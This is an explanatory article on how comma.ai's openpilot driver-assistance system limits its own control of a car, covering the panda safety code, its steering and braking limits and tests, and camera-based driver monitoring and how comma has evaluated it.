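# How comma.ai's openpilot limits its own control of the car: the panda safety code and driver monitoring

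## What openpilot is and why comma says it is safe

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver supervises. The company comma.ai (comma for short), which the programmer George Hotz founded in 2015, develops the software and sells the windshield-mounted device that runs it. More than 30,000 people use it, and it supports over 325 car models. In *openpilot Documentation*, comma lists its functions: adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other traffic; automated lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane; and warnings of a likely collision or a drift out of the lane. A neural network that comma trained on recorded driving works out where the car should go.

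Nobody can guarantee that such a network will always choose well, so comma bases its safety argument on two other mechanisms. A small computer called the panda sits between openpilot and the car and blocks commands outside fixed limits. A camera facing the driver feeds software that raises an alarm when the driver stops paying attention. Regulators must now judge whether these two mechanisms are enough. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, opened an investigation of openpilot on 21 September 2026 after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles killed three people (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026).

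### How openpilot attaches to a car

The control computers in a modern car exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus (controller area network). In a car with factory-installed lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, some of those messages are commands to steer, accelerate or brake, and the car already has the motors to carry them out. openpilot adds no motors. It sends the same kinds of messages as the factory system, so it needs a car with the right factory equipment. For example, according to *Supported Cars*, comma's compatibility table, a 2014–19 Audi A3 must have the factory's adaptive cruise control and Lane Assist.

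An owner buys the device and a harness that connects it to the car's wiring, then installs the software. According to comma's FAQ, *What is openpilot?*, openpilot identifies the model at each start by reading the firmware versions of the car's computers, and in a car it does not recognise, the device works only as a dashcam. In a supported car, openpilot's steering replaces the factory lane keeping. In some models openpilot can also take over the cruise control, while in others, such as the 2025 Acura TLX, the factory system still controls speed and openpilot only steers. comma says other factory safety features, including automatic emergency braking, stay active.

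openpilot is a Level 2 system on the scale that engineers use for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human must supervise it at all times. California's regulations count a vehicle as autonomous only from Level 3 upwards and exclude systems that need a person's active control or monitoring, according to a reader who quoted them in a comment on Brad Templeton's 2016 blog post *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA*. The person behind the wheel of a car running openpilot is therefore still its driver, and comma's FAQ requires that person to keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take control.

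### The comma one

Hotz first planned to sell a finished product, the comma one, a $999 add-on that he launched in September 2016. It would have given recent Honda Civics better versions of the lane keeping and cruise control they already had. comma's blog post of 20 October, which Crowe reprinted in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (2016), already contained the core of the safety argument comma makes today. comma told buyers that they had to pay attention. It guaranteed that stepping on either pedal or pressing the cancel button would return full control to them at once, and that the actuators would stay within the limits that Honda's own system used.

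A week later NHTSA sent comma a letter and an order to answer 15 questions, which Tatarevic (2016) goes through in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. The agency asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device could operate safely, what testing supported the answer, and how comma had made sure that installing it would not have unintended effects on the car. comma had to reply by 10 November or risk a fine of $21,000 a day. NHTSA urged comma to delay sales until it could ensure that the product was safe, but did not forbid them. The agency also disputed the premise of the October post, writing that it was "insufficient" for comma to assert that the driver's responsibilities stayed the same, because some drivers would very probably use the product for more than its intended purpose.

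Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. On Twitter he complained that the agency had opened with threats and made no attempt at dialogue, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). Tatarevic thought the questions were reasonable and that comma could have answered them in a day. A day seems too short, since the question about testing amounted to a request for a safety analysis.

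On 30 November comma published the software as open source, along with plans for a device to run it, initially for certain Honda and Acura models (Fortune, 2016). Giving away code instead of selling a device also changed who carried the legal risk. Most of the lawyers in IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* thought that a user who crashed would be liable and comma would not. One of them, Michael Overly, pointed out that the licence binds only people who accept it, so an injured third party could still sue. comma has since gone back to selling hardware, while its documentation still describes the software as alpha quality, for research only, and "not a product".

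### The argument

In its current safety document, *Safety*, comma calls openpilot a "failsafe passive" system. comma does not define the phrase there, but in engineering a fail-passive system responds to a fault by disengaging, which leaves the task to someone else. comma also says an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use and sets two design requirements. The driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

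An older blog post from comma, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, puts another principle ahead of these two: the driver must always be paying attention. The post also contains most of the reasoning that connects the three. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. In a Level 2 car the driver watches the road at all times and can take over at once.
2. If openpilot does too little, the driver therefore supplies what is missing. In comma's words, "doing nothing is always a safe option".
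3. So openpilot can cause harm only by doing something that the driver cannot stop or correct in time, such as jerking the wheel or continuing to act after the driver has pressed the brake.
4. A small piece of code between openpilot and the CAN bus can prevent both, by checking each message against fixed rules. It needs no knowledge of the road.
5. Hence openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the neural network.

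comma draws a generous conclusion from this. Developers may change the driving model, the interface, the tuning or the sensors as they please, provided they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. One can see the appeal. A neural network has far too many parameters for anyone to check it by reading it, whereas an engineer can read and test a short list of rules. The car itself supplies some further protection, because openpilot uses only messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, and the manufacturer built its own safeguards around those.

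The argument is about harmful action, though, and even there it depends on the driver. Comma cites ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, for its limits. It calculates that under the steering limits a car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be about 2.5 metres per second squared (from d = ½at², with d = 1 and t = 0.9). A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.7-metre American highway lane, has slightly less than a metre to spare on each side, so a steering error at the full permitted rate would carry it to the lane line in about a second. An attentive driver can feel the car move and correct it in that time, but a driver who is looking at a phone may not.

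The panda's checks on commands do not prevent harm when openpilot fails to act. If openpilot does not notice a truck stopped in the lane and keeps its speed, it sends no excessive command for the panda to block. The car can hit the truck while meeting both requirements in comma's safety document, because the driver could have braked at any moment and the car never changed its path abruptly. "Doing nothing" is safe here only in the sense that Level 2 makes the driver responsible for braking. Readers can easily mistake this claim about responsibility for a claim about what will happen to the car.

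comma is open about the failures themselves. In *Limitations* it warns that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or construction barriers, that it may not brake in time when the vehicle ahead stops quickly, and that unmoving vehicles in the lane can defeat its cruise control. The same list shows that protection against harmful action has a price. A cap on braking keeps openpilot from slamming on the brakes for no reason, and it also rules out the hard stop that an emergency calls for; comma names abrupt braking manoeuvres among the situations that openpilot may not handle. The factory's automatic emergency braking may still step in, but that is the carmaker's system and plays no part in comma's reasoning.

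The driver must therefore handle everything the panda cannot prevent, so the safety argument depends on its first step, the assumption that the driver is watching the road. NHTSA made this point in 2016. Templeton, commenting on the agency's letter, called it a paradox that drivers depend more on such a system, and look away from the road more, as it improves. If he is right, a better neural network could weaken the assumption that was supposed to make the network's quality irrelevant to safety.

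comma's answer is driver monitoring, and it warns in *Limitations* that the monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. The monitoring also relies on a neural network of its own, which runs outside the panda. The claim that no functional safety depends on "the neural network" may survive this, if comma means only the network that drives. But then "functional safety" leaves out the one mechanism that supports the first step.

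### Standards, and what it means to observe one

"Functional safety" is a narrow technical term from ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning components. A network that overlooks a stopped truck may be running as designed, on hardware with no fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers shortcomings of that kind, but comma does not mention it in its safety document.

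Engineers working under ISO 26262 begin with a hazard analysis, in which they identify the ways the vehicle could endanger people, assess the risk of each, and derive safety goals from these hazards. They then use other analyses to find the faults that could lead to the hazards, as *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes. In one of these, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they examine how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The MISRA C rules for writing critical software in C restrict constructions that tend to cause errors.

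comma writes that it "observes" ISO 26262 guidelines, that it applies strict coding rules "like MISRA C" to the safety-relevant parts of openpilot, and that it designed for its two requirements after a hazard analysis and an FMEA. To observe a standard is to follow it by one's own account. Certification would mean that an outside assessor had examined the evidence and confirmed that it met the standard, and comma claims no certificate in the document.

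comma also does not appear to have published its hazard analysis or FMEA, which *Safety* mentions but does not link to. This matters more than the missing certificate because, although anyone can check whether the public safety code enforces comma's two requirements, outsiders cannot check how comma arrived at them. They cannot see which hazards comma considered, how it rated a failure to brake for a stopped vehicle, or why it left that hazard to the driver. NHTSA has published such an analysis for automated lane centering, following the ISO 26262 process. It arrived at 5 safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements for the lane centering system, plus 26 additional requirements. These numbers are not directly comparable with comma's two requirements, which comma presents as a "very high level" summary, but NHTSA's readers can see how the requirements were derived from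 the hazards.

### The rules for forks

openpilot is open source, so anyone may publish a modified version, called a fork. comma forbids forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. A fork may change the safety code, but it then loses the right to use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep comma's full set of safety tests, add any tests its changes require, and pass them all. comma bans forks that break the rules, and their users, from its servers.

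The ban can cut users off from comma's online services, such as the one for viewing recorded drives, but its force is limited because the driving software runs on the device in the car and the licence lets anyone change it. Much therefore depends on the fork's developers. Sunnypilot's developers have described their fork, which supports more than 290 car models and changes how the assistance engages, as complying with comma's safety rules "as accurately as possible".

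## The panda safety code: what it blocks and how it is tested

comma keeps the panda's safety code in its opendbc repository where, according to the developer guide *What is a car port?*, each car brand has its own file of safety rules and its own file of tests. The rules differ because the cars do: some accept a steering torque, for example, and others a steering angle.

### One steering command, step by step

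When the panda powers up, it sends nothing to the car until openpilot selects a safety mode, as comma explains in its README for *opendbc*. The released firmware leaves out some modes, including one called "all output". Once openpilot recognises a Toyota, for example, it selects the Toyota mode and starts sending 100 steering messages a second. Each message specifies the torque requested from the power-steering motor.

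The panda first checks each message's type. It lets through only types on the list for the car's brand, and some of those must meet further conditions. For example, *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, one of comma's tests for Hyundai cars, covers messages openpilot can send to imitate a press of the car's cruise-control buttons. The panda must always block "set", may allow "resume" only while openpilot already has permission to control the car, and may allow "cancel" only while cruise control is on. openpilot therefore cannot engage itself by imitating the driver's button press.

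Next the panda checks controls_allowed, a yes-or-no state it derives from the car's own messages. In most cars this state follows the factory cruise control, becoming "yes" when the driver switches it on and "no" when the driver cancels it. Where openpilot handles the speed itself, the driver sets the state by pressing a cruise button. Pressing the brake must always set it to "no" immediately. Under requirements that comma set out in 2018, the panda then blocks every nonzero steering, acceleration or braking command until the driver engages the system again.

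Finally, the panda compares the requested torque with the actuator limits. If the request exceeds them, the panda drops the whole message rather than reducing the torque to the limit. A message that passes goes out on the CAN bus, and the car applies its own checks. A Toyota's power steering does not respond to torque requests beyond the range that comma uses, and its engine computer ignores acceleration requests while cruise control is off.

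The factory camera still sends steering commands. The harness splits one of the car's CAN buses in two and connects the panda between the halves, so the panda can block the camera messages that openpilot replaces and forward the rest.

The accelerator used to be a third way to disengage openpilot. In 2016 and again in 2018, comma promised that either pedal would return control to the driver. When comma published *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the accelerator still disengaged openpilot by default, but the panda had a flag, which comma labelled "unsafe", that let the driver accelerate without disengaging. comma justified the flag by noting that GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot allow the same thing. In the current *Safety* document, comma promises only that the brake pedal and the cancel button will return control. The change is convenient for drivers who want to speed up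 briefly while openpilot keeps steering, but drivers can no longer count on both pedals to disengage it.

### Disagreement and silence

openpilot and the panda read the same messages from the car, but with separate code, and they sometimes reach different conclusions about, for instance, whether the driver is braking. The panda then prevails, because it can block openpilot's messages and openpilot cannot overrule it. If the blocking goes on too long, the car's own computers may report a fault, and openpilot disengages at once.

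comma has published figures on how often this happened in one old release, version 0.8.12, from around 2022. Over 40,189 hours of engaged driving it counted 432 immediate disengagements that it traced to such disagreements, or one every 93 hours. (comma was aiming for 1,000 hours between unplanned disengagements of all kinds.) It blamed bugs in the support for particular cars and fixed several of them in the next release, so the rate says little about openpilot today. It does show that the panda's veto operates on real roads, and that the veto has a cost, since the driver gets the steering back without having asked for it.

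If openpilot freezes, the panda has nothing to check and sends no steering commands of its own, so the motor stops helping. On a straight road this is harmless for a moment or two, but in a bend the car runs wide. In 2018, comma required that after a sudden loss of steering torque in a turn, the driver have at least one second before the car leaves its path significantly. The panda cannot supply the missing torque, so the limit on how hard openpilot may steer has to be low enough to give the driver that second.

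Messages from the car can also stop arriving. The panda needs them to detect whether the driver is braking, and an old "brake not pressed" message may no longer be true. comma's tests therefore require the panda to treat its information about the car as invalid after two seconds without messages.

### The steering limits

comma's Toyota code from 2024 contains these constants. openpilot keeps its own requests within them, and the panda separately enforces limits on torque, on how fast the torque rises, and on acceleration and braking.

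| Limit | Value | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | 1,500 units in either direction | Full permitted torque |
| Increase per message | 15 units | Zero to full in 1.0 second |
| Decrease per message | 25 units | Full to zero in 0.6 seconds |
| Excess over the torque the motor reports | 350 units | 23% of full torque |
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² | openpilot asks for at most 1.5 |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | About 140 m to stop from 70 mph |

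openpilot sends 100 messages a second. At 15 units per message, it needs 1,500 / 15 = 100 messages, or one second, to reach full torque. Toyotas that use an older method of steering control get only 10 units per message, so they take 1.5 seconds.

The fourth row covers cases where the motor does not deliver the torque openpilot requests. A Toyota reports the torque its steering motor is producing, and openpilot's request may not exceed that by more than 350 units. If the car's power steering holds the motor back, the request must come down too. For cars like the Chevrolet Volt, comma has suggested a more direct rule, which reduces the permitted torque when it acts against the driver's hands. Both rules are meant to let the driver always overpower openpilot. In 2018, comma required that a driver need less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque to correct openpilot. On a steering wheel 38 cm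 across, that takes about 16 newtons at the rim, roughly the force needed to hold up a 1.6 kg bag.

A torque limit restricts the car's movement only indirectly. comma relates the two with a figure of one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, or about 2.5 m/s², which is its interpretation of what ISO 11270 permits and not a measurement of any particular car. One vehicle data sheet, *toyota camry 2021 24*, gives a maximum sideways acceleration of about 2.37 m/s², while *toyota avalon hybrid 2022* gives about 2.78. At those constant accelerations, the Camry would take 0.92 seconds to move one metre and the Avalon 0.85. Both times are close to comma's 0.9 seconds, but the Avalon would move faster than that figure allows.

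The calculation leaves out the gradual build-up of torque, which gives the driver more time. Suppose a Toyota is travelling straight when openpilot makes the worst permitted error, and the car's sideways acceleration rises steadily with the torque, from zero to 2.5 m/s² over one second. During that second the car moves sideways by 2.5 × t³ / 6 metres, so it has moved only 0.3 metres after 0.9 seconds, and it takes about 1.35 seconds to move a full metre. The build-up doesn't help when openpilot fails in a bend. If openpilot is holding the car in the curve at 2.5 m/s² and suddenly stops steering, the car can drift a metre off its path in as little as 0.9 seconds, slightly less than the second that comma required in 2018.

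Cars that accept something other than torque need different limits. Some newer Toyotas take a steering angle, and comma limits how fast that angle may change. At 75 mph the limit is 7.5 degrees a second, which comma estimates lets sideways acceleration grow by about 2 m/s² each second. If the car were heading straight, a steering error would take about 1.4 seconds to move it one metre sideways. Fords take a curvature, which specifies how tightly the car should turn. comma's Ford tests used a maximum of 0.02 per metre, a bend with a radius of 50 metres. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), that bend would require 12.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the maximum alone could not protect anyone on a highway. The tests also limited how quickly the curvature could change and, above 10 metres per second, how far the requested curvature could differ from the car's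 actual curvature.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, gives reasons to doubt that a second or so is enough time for a driver to respond. He writes that people begin to respond within a fraction of a second at best, and can easily take tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. Drivers also become slower as they come to trust the automation. He considers sudden swerves that an ordinary driver cannot correct in time to be design defects, and says nobody should blame the driver for them.

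Drivers probably react to a wheel that pulls the wrong way in a time near the quick end of this range, especially if they can feel the pull in their hands. But a driver using openpilot may have both hands off the wheel. In the Toyota example above, if the driver takes two seconds to respond, the car will have moved 2.9 metres to the side, most of the way into the next lane.

### The limits on speed

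In 2018, comma gave the braking cap as 3.5 m/s² and described its limits on acceleration and braking as more conservative than the relevant ISO standard. The 2024 Toyota code has the same braking cap. An older description of the Toyota limits gave a lower cap of 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s².

The stopping distance from a speed v at constant deceleration a is v² / 2a. From 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a car braking at openpilot's cap of 3.5 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop. At 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, it needs about 61 metres. At the point where the hard-braking car stops, the car braking at openpilot's cap is still doing more than 50 mph. So at highway speed, openpilot must see a stopped truck from well over a hundred metres away to stop in time, or the driver must brake harder.

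But limiting braking to 3.5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² gives a following driver more time to react when openpilot brakes for something that is not there. The acceleration limit is easier to justify because no emergency that openpilot handles calls for hard acceleration. Two seconds of unwanted acceleration at the 2 m/s² limit add about 9 mph, and the driver can end the acceleration by touching the brake.

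### Why comma uses only the carmaker's messages

The motor in an electric power-steering system has roughly one horsepower and can put more torque on the wheel than the driver can. According to comma, this is why carmakers build these systems to ASIL-D, the most demanding safety level in ISO 26262. The panda does not have that rating, as comma has acknowledged, and neither did the EON, the device that ran openpilot at the time.

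comma therefore steers only with messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance. The power-steering computer limits the torque that such messages can produce, usually with the car's speed taken into account, so a part with the highest rating still stands behind the panda. If the panda failed and let everything through, an assistance message could still get no more torque than the manufacturer allowed. This makes the missing rating much less worrying than it sounds, as long as nobody finds another way to steer the car.

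There are at least two. One is a device that alters the signal from the sensor that measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The power steering then adds torque as if the driver were turning the wheel. According to comma, Waymo controlled its early cars this way, but comma says it would not feel comfortable building such a device because a mistake could leave the driver physically unable to steer.

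The other is to misuse the automatic parking mode that many cars have. Parking takes a lot of torque, so the power steering allows high torque, but only at low speed. Someone can get around this limit by sending the power steering a false speed of 5 mph while the car is on the highway. comma tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip, deliberately sending extreme commands, which engineers call injection testing. The comma employee who described the test thought the car was going to flip over. comma concluded that the wheel could move fast enough to send the car off the road before even an attentive driver could react.

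A better panda could not solve the problem either. External code would have to limit the steering by reading the wheel's angle from a sensor on the CAN bus, and carmakers did not design that sensor for a safety-critical job. comma warns that the sensor can glitch or fail in many ways, usually without consequence, because nothing critical depends on it. The Prius test is a single anecdote without published measurements, but it shows that comma's whole argument for a simple panda depends on the power steering already restricting what openpilot can do.

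### How comma tests the code

comma runs several kinds of check on the safety code, which it lists in *opendbc*. A program called cppcheck reads the C code without running it and looks for suspicious constructions, and comma sets the compiler to reject code that produces any of a wide range of warnings. These checks can find slips such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. A cppcheck add-on looks for violations of the MISRA rules. comma also checks the checker with a mutation test: it plants deliberate violations in the code and confirms that the add-on reports them. The mutation test that comma describes covers only the MISRA rules. It does not show what would happen if someone altered a torque limit, because catching that is the job of the unit tests.

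A unit test puts the safety code in a particular state, gives it a message and checks whether the code allows or blocks the message, as in the Hyundai button example. comma has unit tests for every supported car variant. It also enforces 100% line coverage, well above that of much production software, so a change cannot pass unless the tests run every line of the safety code.

Still, full coverage guarantees only that the tests run every line, not that they try every combination of conditions. If comma had set the braking cap at 7 m/s² and written the same number into the test, the tests would still run every line and pass, and the car could brake twice as hard. Unit tests show that the code enforces the numbers comma chose. Evidence that those numbers are right has to come from the standards, the hazard analysis that comma has not published, and injection tests in real cars. comma says in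 *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that it wrote the panda's limits after doing such tests, but it gives no results there.

Software-in-the-loop tests, which run the real software without a car, check for a different risk, that the panda misreads the vehicle. According to *openpilot Documentation*, comma runs such tests on every commit, or recorded change to openpilot's code. Qodo's *Validating Vehicle Model Safety Systems in openpilot* reproduces one set. One test feeds messages from a recorded drive of each car model to both openpilot and the panda's safety code. Their results must match on whether the driver is pressing a pedal and whether the car is moving, and the test also checks controls_allowed against the cruise control's state or the driver's button presses. One mismatch is normally enough to fail the test. Another test picks a message type at random and fills it with random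 data, up to 300 times by default, to look for mismatches that ordinary driving would not reveal. A third checks that the panda does not block routine messages.

These tests target the fault behind the 432 disengagements. They have gaps, which are noted in the code. Some car models have no recorded drive, so the tests skip them. For the Honda Pilot and Ridgeline, the programmers made an exception for a known brake pedal mismatch, with a note to remove the exception once someone resolves the mismatch. Because the tests compare two programs, they cannot catch a mistake that both programs make.

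comma also tests the physical panda. According to its firmware README, *Welcome to panda*, a hardware-in-the-loop test loads the code onto every version of the device still in use, repeats some of the safety checks, and measures whether messages get through on every bus and how long they take. This can reveal a timing fault or a broken connection that no simulation on a desktop computer would show. Before each release comma drives the software in real cars as well. Such drives are good at finding common problems and nearly useless for rare ones, as comma itself has pointed out: ten miles without trouble cannot distinguish a system that fails catastrophically every thousand miles from one that fails every million.

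openpilot has one more safeguard, the "excessive actuation checks" that comma forbids forks to weaken. comma lists them in *Safety* separately from the code in opendbc but does not explain there how they work. A check on the car's measured movement would complement the panda well. The panda judges a Toyota's steering by the torque that openpilot requests, and the same torque can move a Camry and an Avalon by different amounts.

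## Driver monitoring: how it works and what comma has measured

In 2018, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a Tesla driver on Autopilot died after hitting a guardrail, comma published *Safety and Driver Attention*. openpilot was then making several minor mistakes on every drive, so nobody could think it drove better than a human. comma expected this to change. Once mistakes came hours apart, drivers might start to trust the software too much, which is in effect Templeton's paradox. comma promised to make driver monitoring mandatory while openpilot was good enough to invite trust but still worse than a human.

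comma began by collecting video. openpilot 0.4.4 added a setting, off by default, that recorded the driver and uploaded the footage, and comma rewarded users who switched it on with extra "comma points". The first working version of the monitoring had simple timings, according to CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack*. If the driver looked down or away for more than 2 seconds, a warning appeared on the screen, which is an odd way to reach someone who isn't looking. After 6 seconds openpilot stayed engaged but slowed the car gently, eventually to a stop, and kept beeping until the driver disengaged it.

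### From camera image to alert

The monitoring network estimates from each image of the driver the probability that a face is visible, the position of the face and the angles of the head, how uncertain those head measurements are, and whether each eye is visible or closed. It also estimates whether the driver is ready to take over, and newer models detect phone use. Qodo's *Testing Driver Monitoring System Behavior in OpenPilot* reproduces comma's test code from a release before 0.11.1, in which the network runs ten times a second.

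Ordinary program rules then decide whether the driver is distracted. They apply separate limits to how far the head tilts up or down and how far it turns to the side. Drivers sit differently, so openpilot learns each driver's usual head position during the drive. comma later restricted this learning because a driver who sat oddly for the first few minutes could make the monitoring too lax or too strict. The rules also use the car's speed and the driving network's estimate of how likely it is that the car should brake.

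While the driver stays distracted, a countdown runs through three alert stages, which comma's programmers call green, orange and red. The tests specify what must happen at each stage:

| Situation | Required result |
|---|---|
| Driver looks back at the road during orange | Alert clears |
| Driver touches the wheel during orange but keeps looking away | Alert stays |
| Driver moves out of the camera's view during orange or red | Alert stays |
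| Camera sees no face; driver touches the wheel during orange | Alert clears |
| Camera sees no face; a face then appears for half a second during orange | Alert drops to green |
| Driver looks back or touches the wheel during red | Alert stays until the driver disengages |
| Driver is distracted while the car waits at a traffic light | No alert beyond green until the car moves |

Several of these rules stop drivers from cheating, and comma has closed another loophole. Steering or pressing the accelerator while openpilot is engaged used to restart the countdown, so a driver who often nudged the wheel could look away for longer without an alert. These actions no longer restart the countdown while the camera can see a face.

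When the camera cannot see a face, or the network's estimate of the head's position remains too uncertain, openpilot runs the countdown on separate timings and lets the driver reset it by touching the steering wheel. This keeps openpilot usable, but a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

The tests use made-up network outputs, so they check the alert rules but not how accurately the network perceives the driver. They represent every distracted driver as someone with closed eyes. They also set the readiness outputs to zero, with a programmer's note to test them later.

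Suppose a driver at 70 mph looks down at a phone. The head tilts past its limit, the estimated probability of phone use rises, and the countdown starts. Under comma's original 2018 timings, which it has since revised, the first warning comes after 2 seconds, when the car has travelled 63 metres. If the driver looks up at once, takes another second to react and then brakes hard at 8 m/s², the car needs 92 metres more. The driver can therefore avoid a stopped truck only if it was at least 155 metres away when they looked down. A driver who misses the warning and looks up only when the car begins to slow, after 6 seconds, needs 280 metres in total. Monitoring can shorten a long look at a phone, but under these timings a look of less than 2 seconds would not trigger a warning.

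### When the driver ignores the alerts

comma has described two different responses to a driver who stays distracted. In the 2018 version, openpilot kept steering while it slowed the car. In its FAQ, *What is openpilot?*, comma writes that openpilot disengages. The test code fits the 2018 account better, since the red alert continues until the driver disengages.

The difference matters because, in comma's safety argument, "doing nothing" is safe only when the driver is watching, and a red alert means the driver probably isn't. If openpilot stopped steering then, it would hand control to someone who had just ignored two earlier alerts. Slowing down while still steering is the better choice, although stopping in a highway lane is also hazardous. Openpilot cannot slow the car this way when the factory system controls the speed, because it has no braking commands to send in those cars.

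A driver can clear a red alert by disengaging openpilot and engaging it again, and in one test half a second of disengagement is enough. To keep drivers from doing this indefinitely, openpilot refuses to engage after repeated red alerts. The tests that Qodo reproduces do not cover this lockout.

The monitoring runs outside the panda, which enforces none of these rules. If the driver fell asleep, the panda would still pass permitted steering commands. Developers of a fork can remove the monitoring without changing the panda's code, although comma forbids this.

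### Teaching the network what distraction looks like

To train the monitoring network, comma needs many images labelled to show whether the driver is distracted. Labelling by hand is expensive, so for version 0.9.0 comma tried to get the labels from driving logs it already had, as it explains in *openpilot 0.9.0*.

comma started by asking whether the driver is ready to take over, which is what monitoring is supposed to determine. The logs record every time a driver disengages or overrides openpilot, so comma could train the network to predict from an image whether the driver would intervene in the next few seconds. This gave it examples of readiness. For the opposite, comma used the contrast between parked and moving cars, assuming that people pay much less attention to the road when parked.

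The resulting network caught subtle distractions that the older rules missed, but it also flagged relaxed drivers who were watching the road with their heads tilted. comma labelled a handful of such images by hand, trained a helper model to tell relaxed drivers from distracted ones, and used it to correct the labels for the whole dataset. comma reports that the released model detected 15% more distractions through this method, with no additional false alarms.

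This is an efficient idea, but both kinds of label are indirect. A driver who looks up from a phone and brakes at the last moment has intervened, and the log alone doesn't show how late the braking was. Someone who does nothing may be ready to act but have no reason to. comma had also recently begun giving the network the camera's full image, so the network might learn to recognise a parked car from its surroundings instead of learning what an inattentive person looks like. The helper model may have removed some of these errors, but comma does not say how many images the 15% figure is based on.

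The training data also depend on who shares video. *openpilot 0.10.3* explains that the camera in comma's newest device, the comma four, is in a different position from those in the two previous models, so the network needs footage from the new position. The company asked owners to turn on recording and uploading for the driver camera. People who intend to text while driving seem less likely to agree, although the network most needs examples of their behaviour.

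### Phone use in version 0.11.1

For version 0.11.1, released in 2026, comma changed how it labels phone use. It previously trained a classifier on hand-labelled images. Now it shows each training image to a large vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures, and asks whether the driver is using a phone. The model's answer is limited to one token (a word or part of a word), and comma uses the probability it assigns to "yes" as the label. Comma then trains the smaller network that runs in the car on these labels.

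To check the method, comma labelled 1,000 images of drivers by hand. It also collected 80 harder images in which a phone was mounted on the dashboard but not in use. comma reports that the new method found more drivers holding phones, raised fewer false alarms and classified all 80 mounted phones correctly.

A stricter detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more phones. comma notes that false alarms on mounted phones fell to zero at a threshold that caught about half of the drivers using phones. Even with zero errors in 80 images, the true error rate could be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the images were a random sample. comma reports these results for the vision-language model that supplies the labels, and gives no separate error rates for the network that monitors the driver in the car.

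comma then looked at whether drivers changed their behaviour. It took 71 devices and compared footage from the 60 days before the new model arrived with footage from the 20 days after. It ran the same improved detector over both sets, so the result cannot come from one detector being more sensitive than the other. Detected phone use fell significantly while openpilot was engaged, and fell slightly while it was not. comma concludes that drivers reduced their phone use overall.

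The comparison has no control group of similar drivers who kept the old model over the same weeks, so comma cannot rule out that phone use would have fallen anyway, for example because people were making different trips. Driving without openpilot provides a limited comparison. Phone use fell slightly there too, which fits two explanations. If that small drop reflects a general trend, the trend may explain a similar part of the larger drop with openpilot engaged, and the new alerts may explain the rest. If the alerts also changed drivers' habits when openpilot was off, as comma suggests, they explain both drops.

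A control group would not solve every problem, because comma measured phone use with the same detector that triggers the alerts. Drivers who learned to hold their phones where the camera could not recognise them would be counted as having stopped using them. Twenty days is also too short to tell whether a habit will last. The 71 devices represent about 0.2% of the cars that use comma's devices, and they ran development versions of openpilot, which attract enthusiasts who may well have known that phone detection had improved.

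So the comparison is reasonable evidence that detected phone use fell on these devices, but weak evidence about how much the new model would change ordinary owners' behaviour. comma could easily get much better evidence by giving the next model to a random half of its users a few weeks early.

### Fewer alerts

Version 0.11.1 also lets drivers turn their heads further in the direction of the steering, because the old limits could treat looking into a curve as distraction. This change removed about 7% of all alerts. comma changed the rule for stops too, so that a distracted driver no longer gets an audible alert at the moment the car moves off.

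Insurance researchers Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that watches the driver even when no automation is active. Only 4% had turned it off in their user profiles, most often because it gave too many alerts. Asked what they had been doing when they got an alert they thought was false, 52% of drivers mentioned changing lanes, which supports comma's decision to allow for necessary head movements. But 37% mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, and those alerts were probably correct. Fewer alerts are therefore an improvement only if most of those removed were mistaken, and comma's 7% figure does not separate mistaken alerts from useful ones.

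### Do cameras keep drivers attentive?

The best direct comparison of camera and steering-wheel monitoring comes from highway tests by the American motoring organisation AAA (2022). The test drivers took their hands off the wheel and either looked down or faced away from the road, by day and by night. Drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the time with systems that watched them with a camera as with systems that inferred attention from the steering wheel. This supports comma's use of a camera and counts against its fallback to wheel touch. However, AAA's drivers looked away because the test required it, so the result is better evidence of how well the systems interrupt a distracted driver than of how often owners become distracted.

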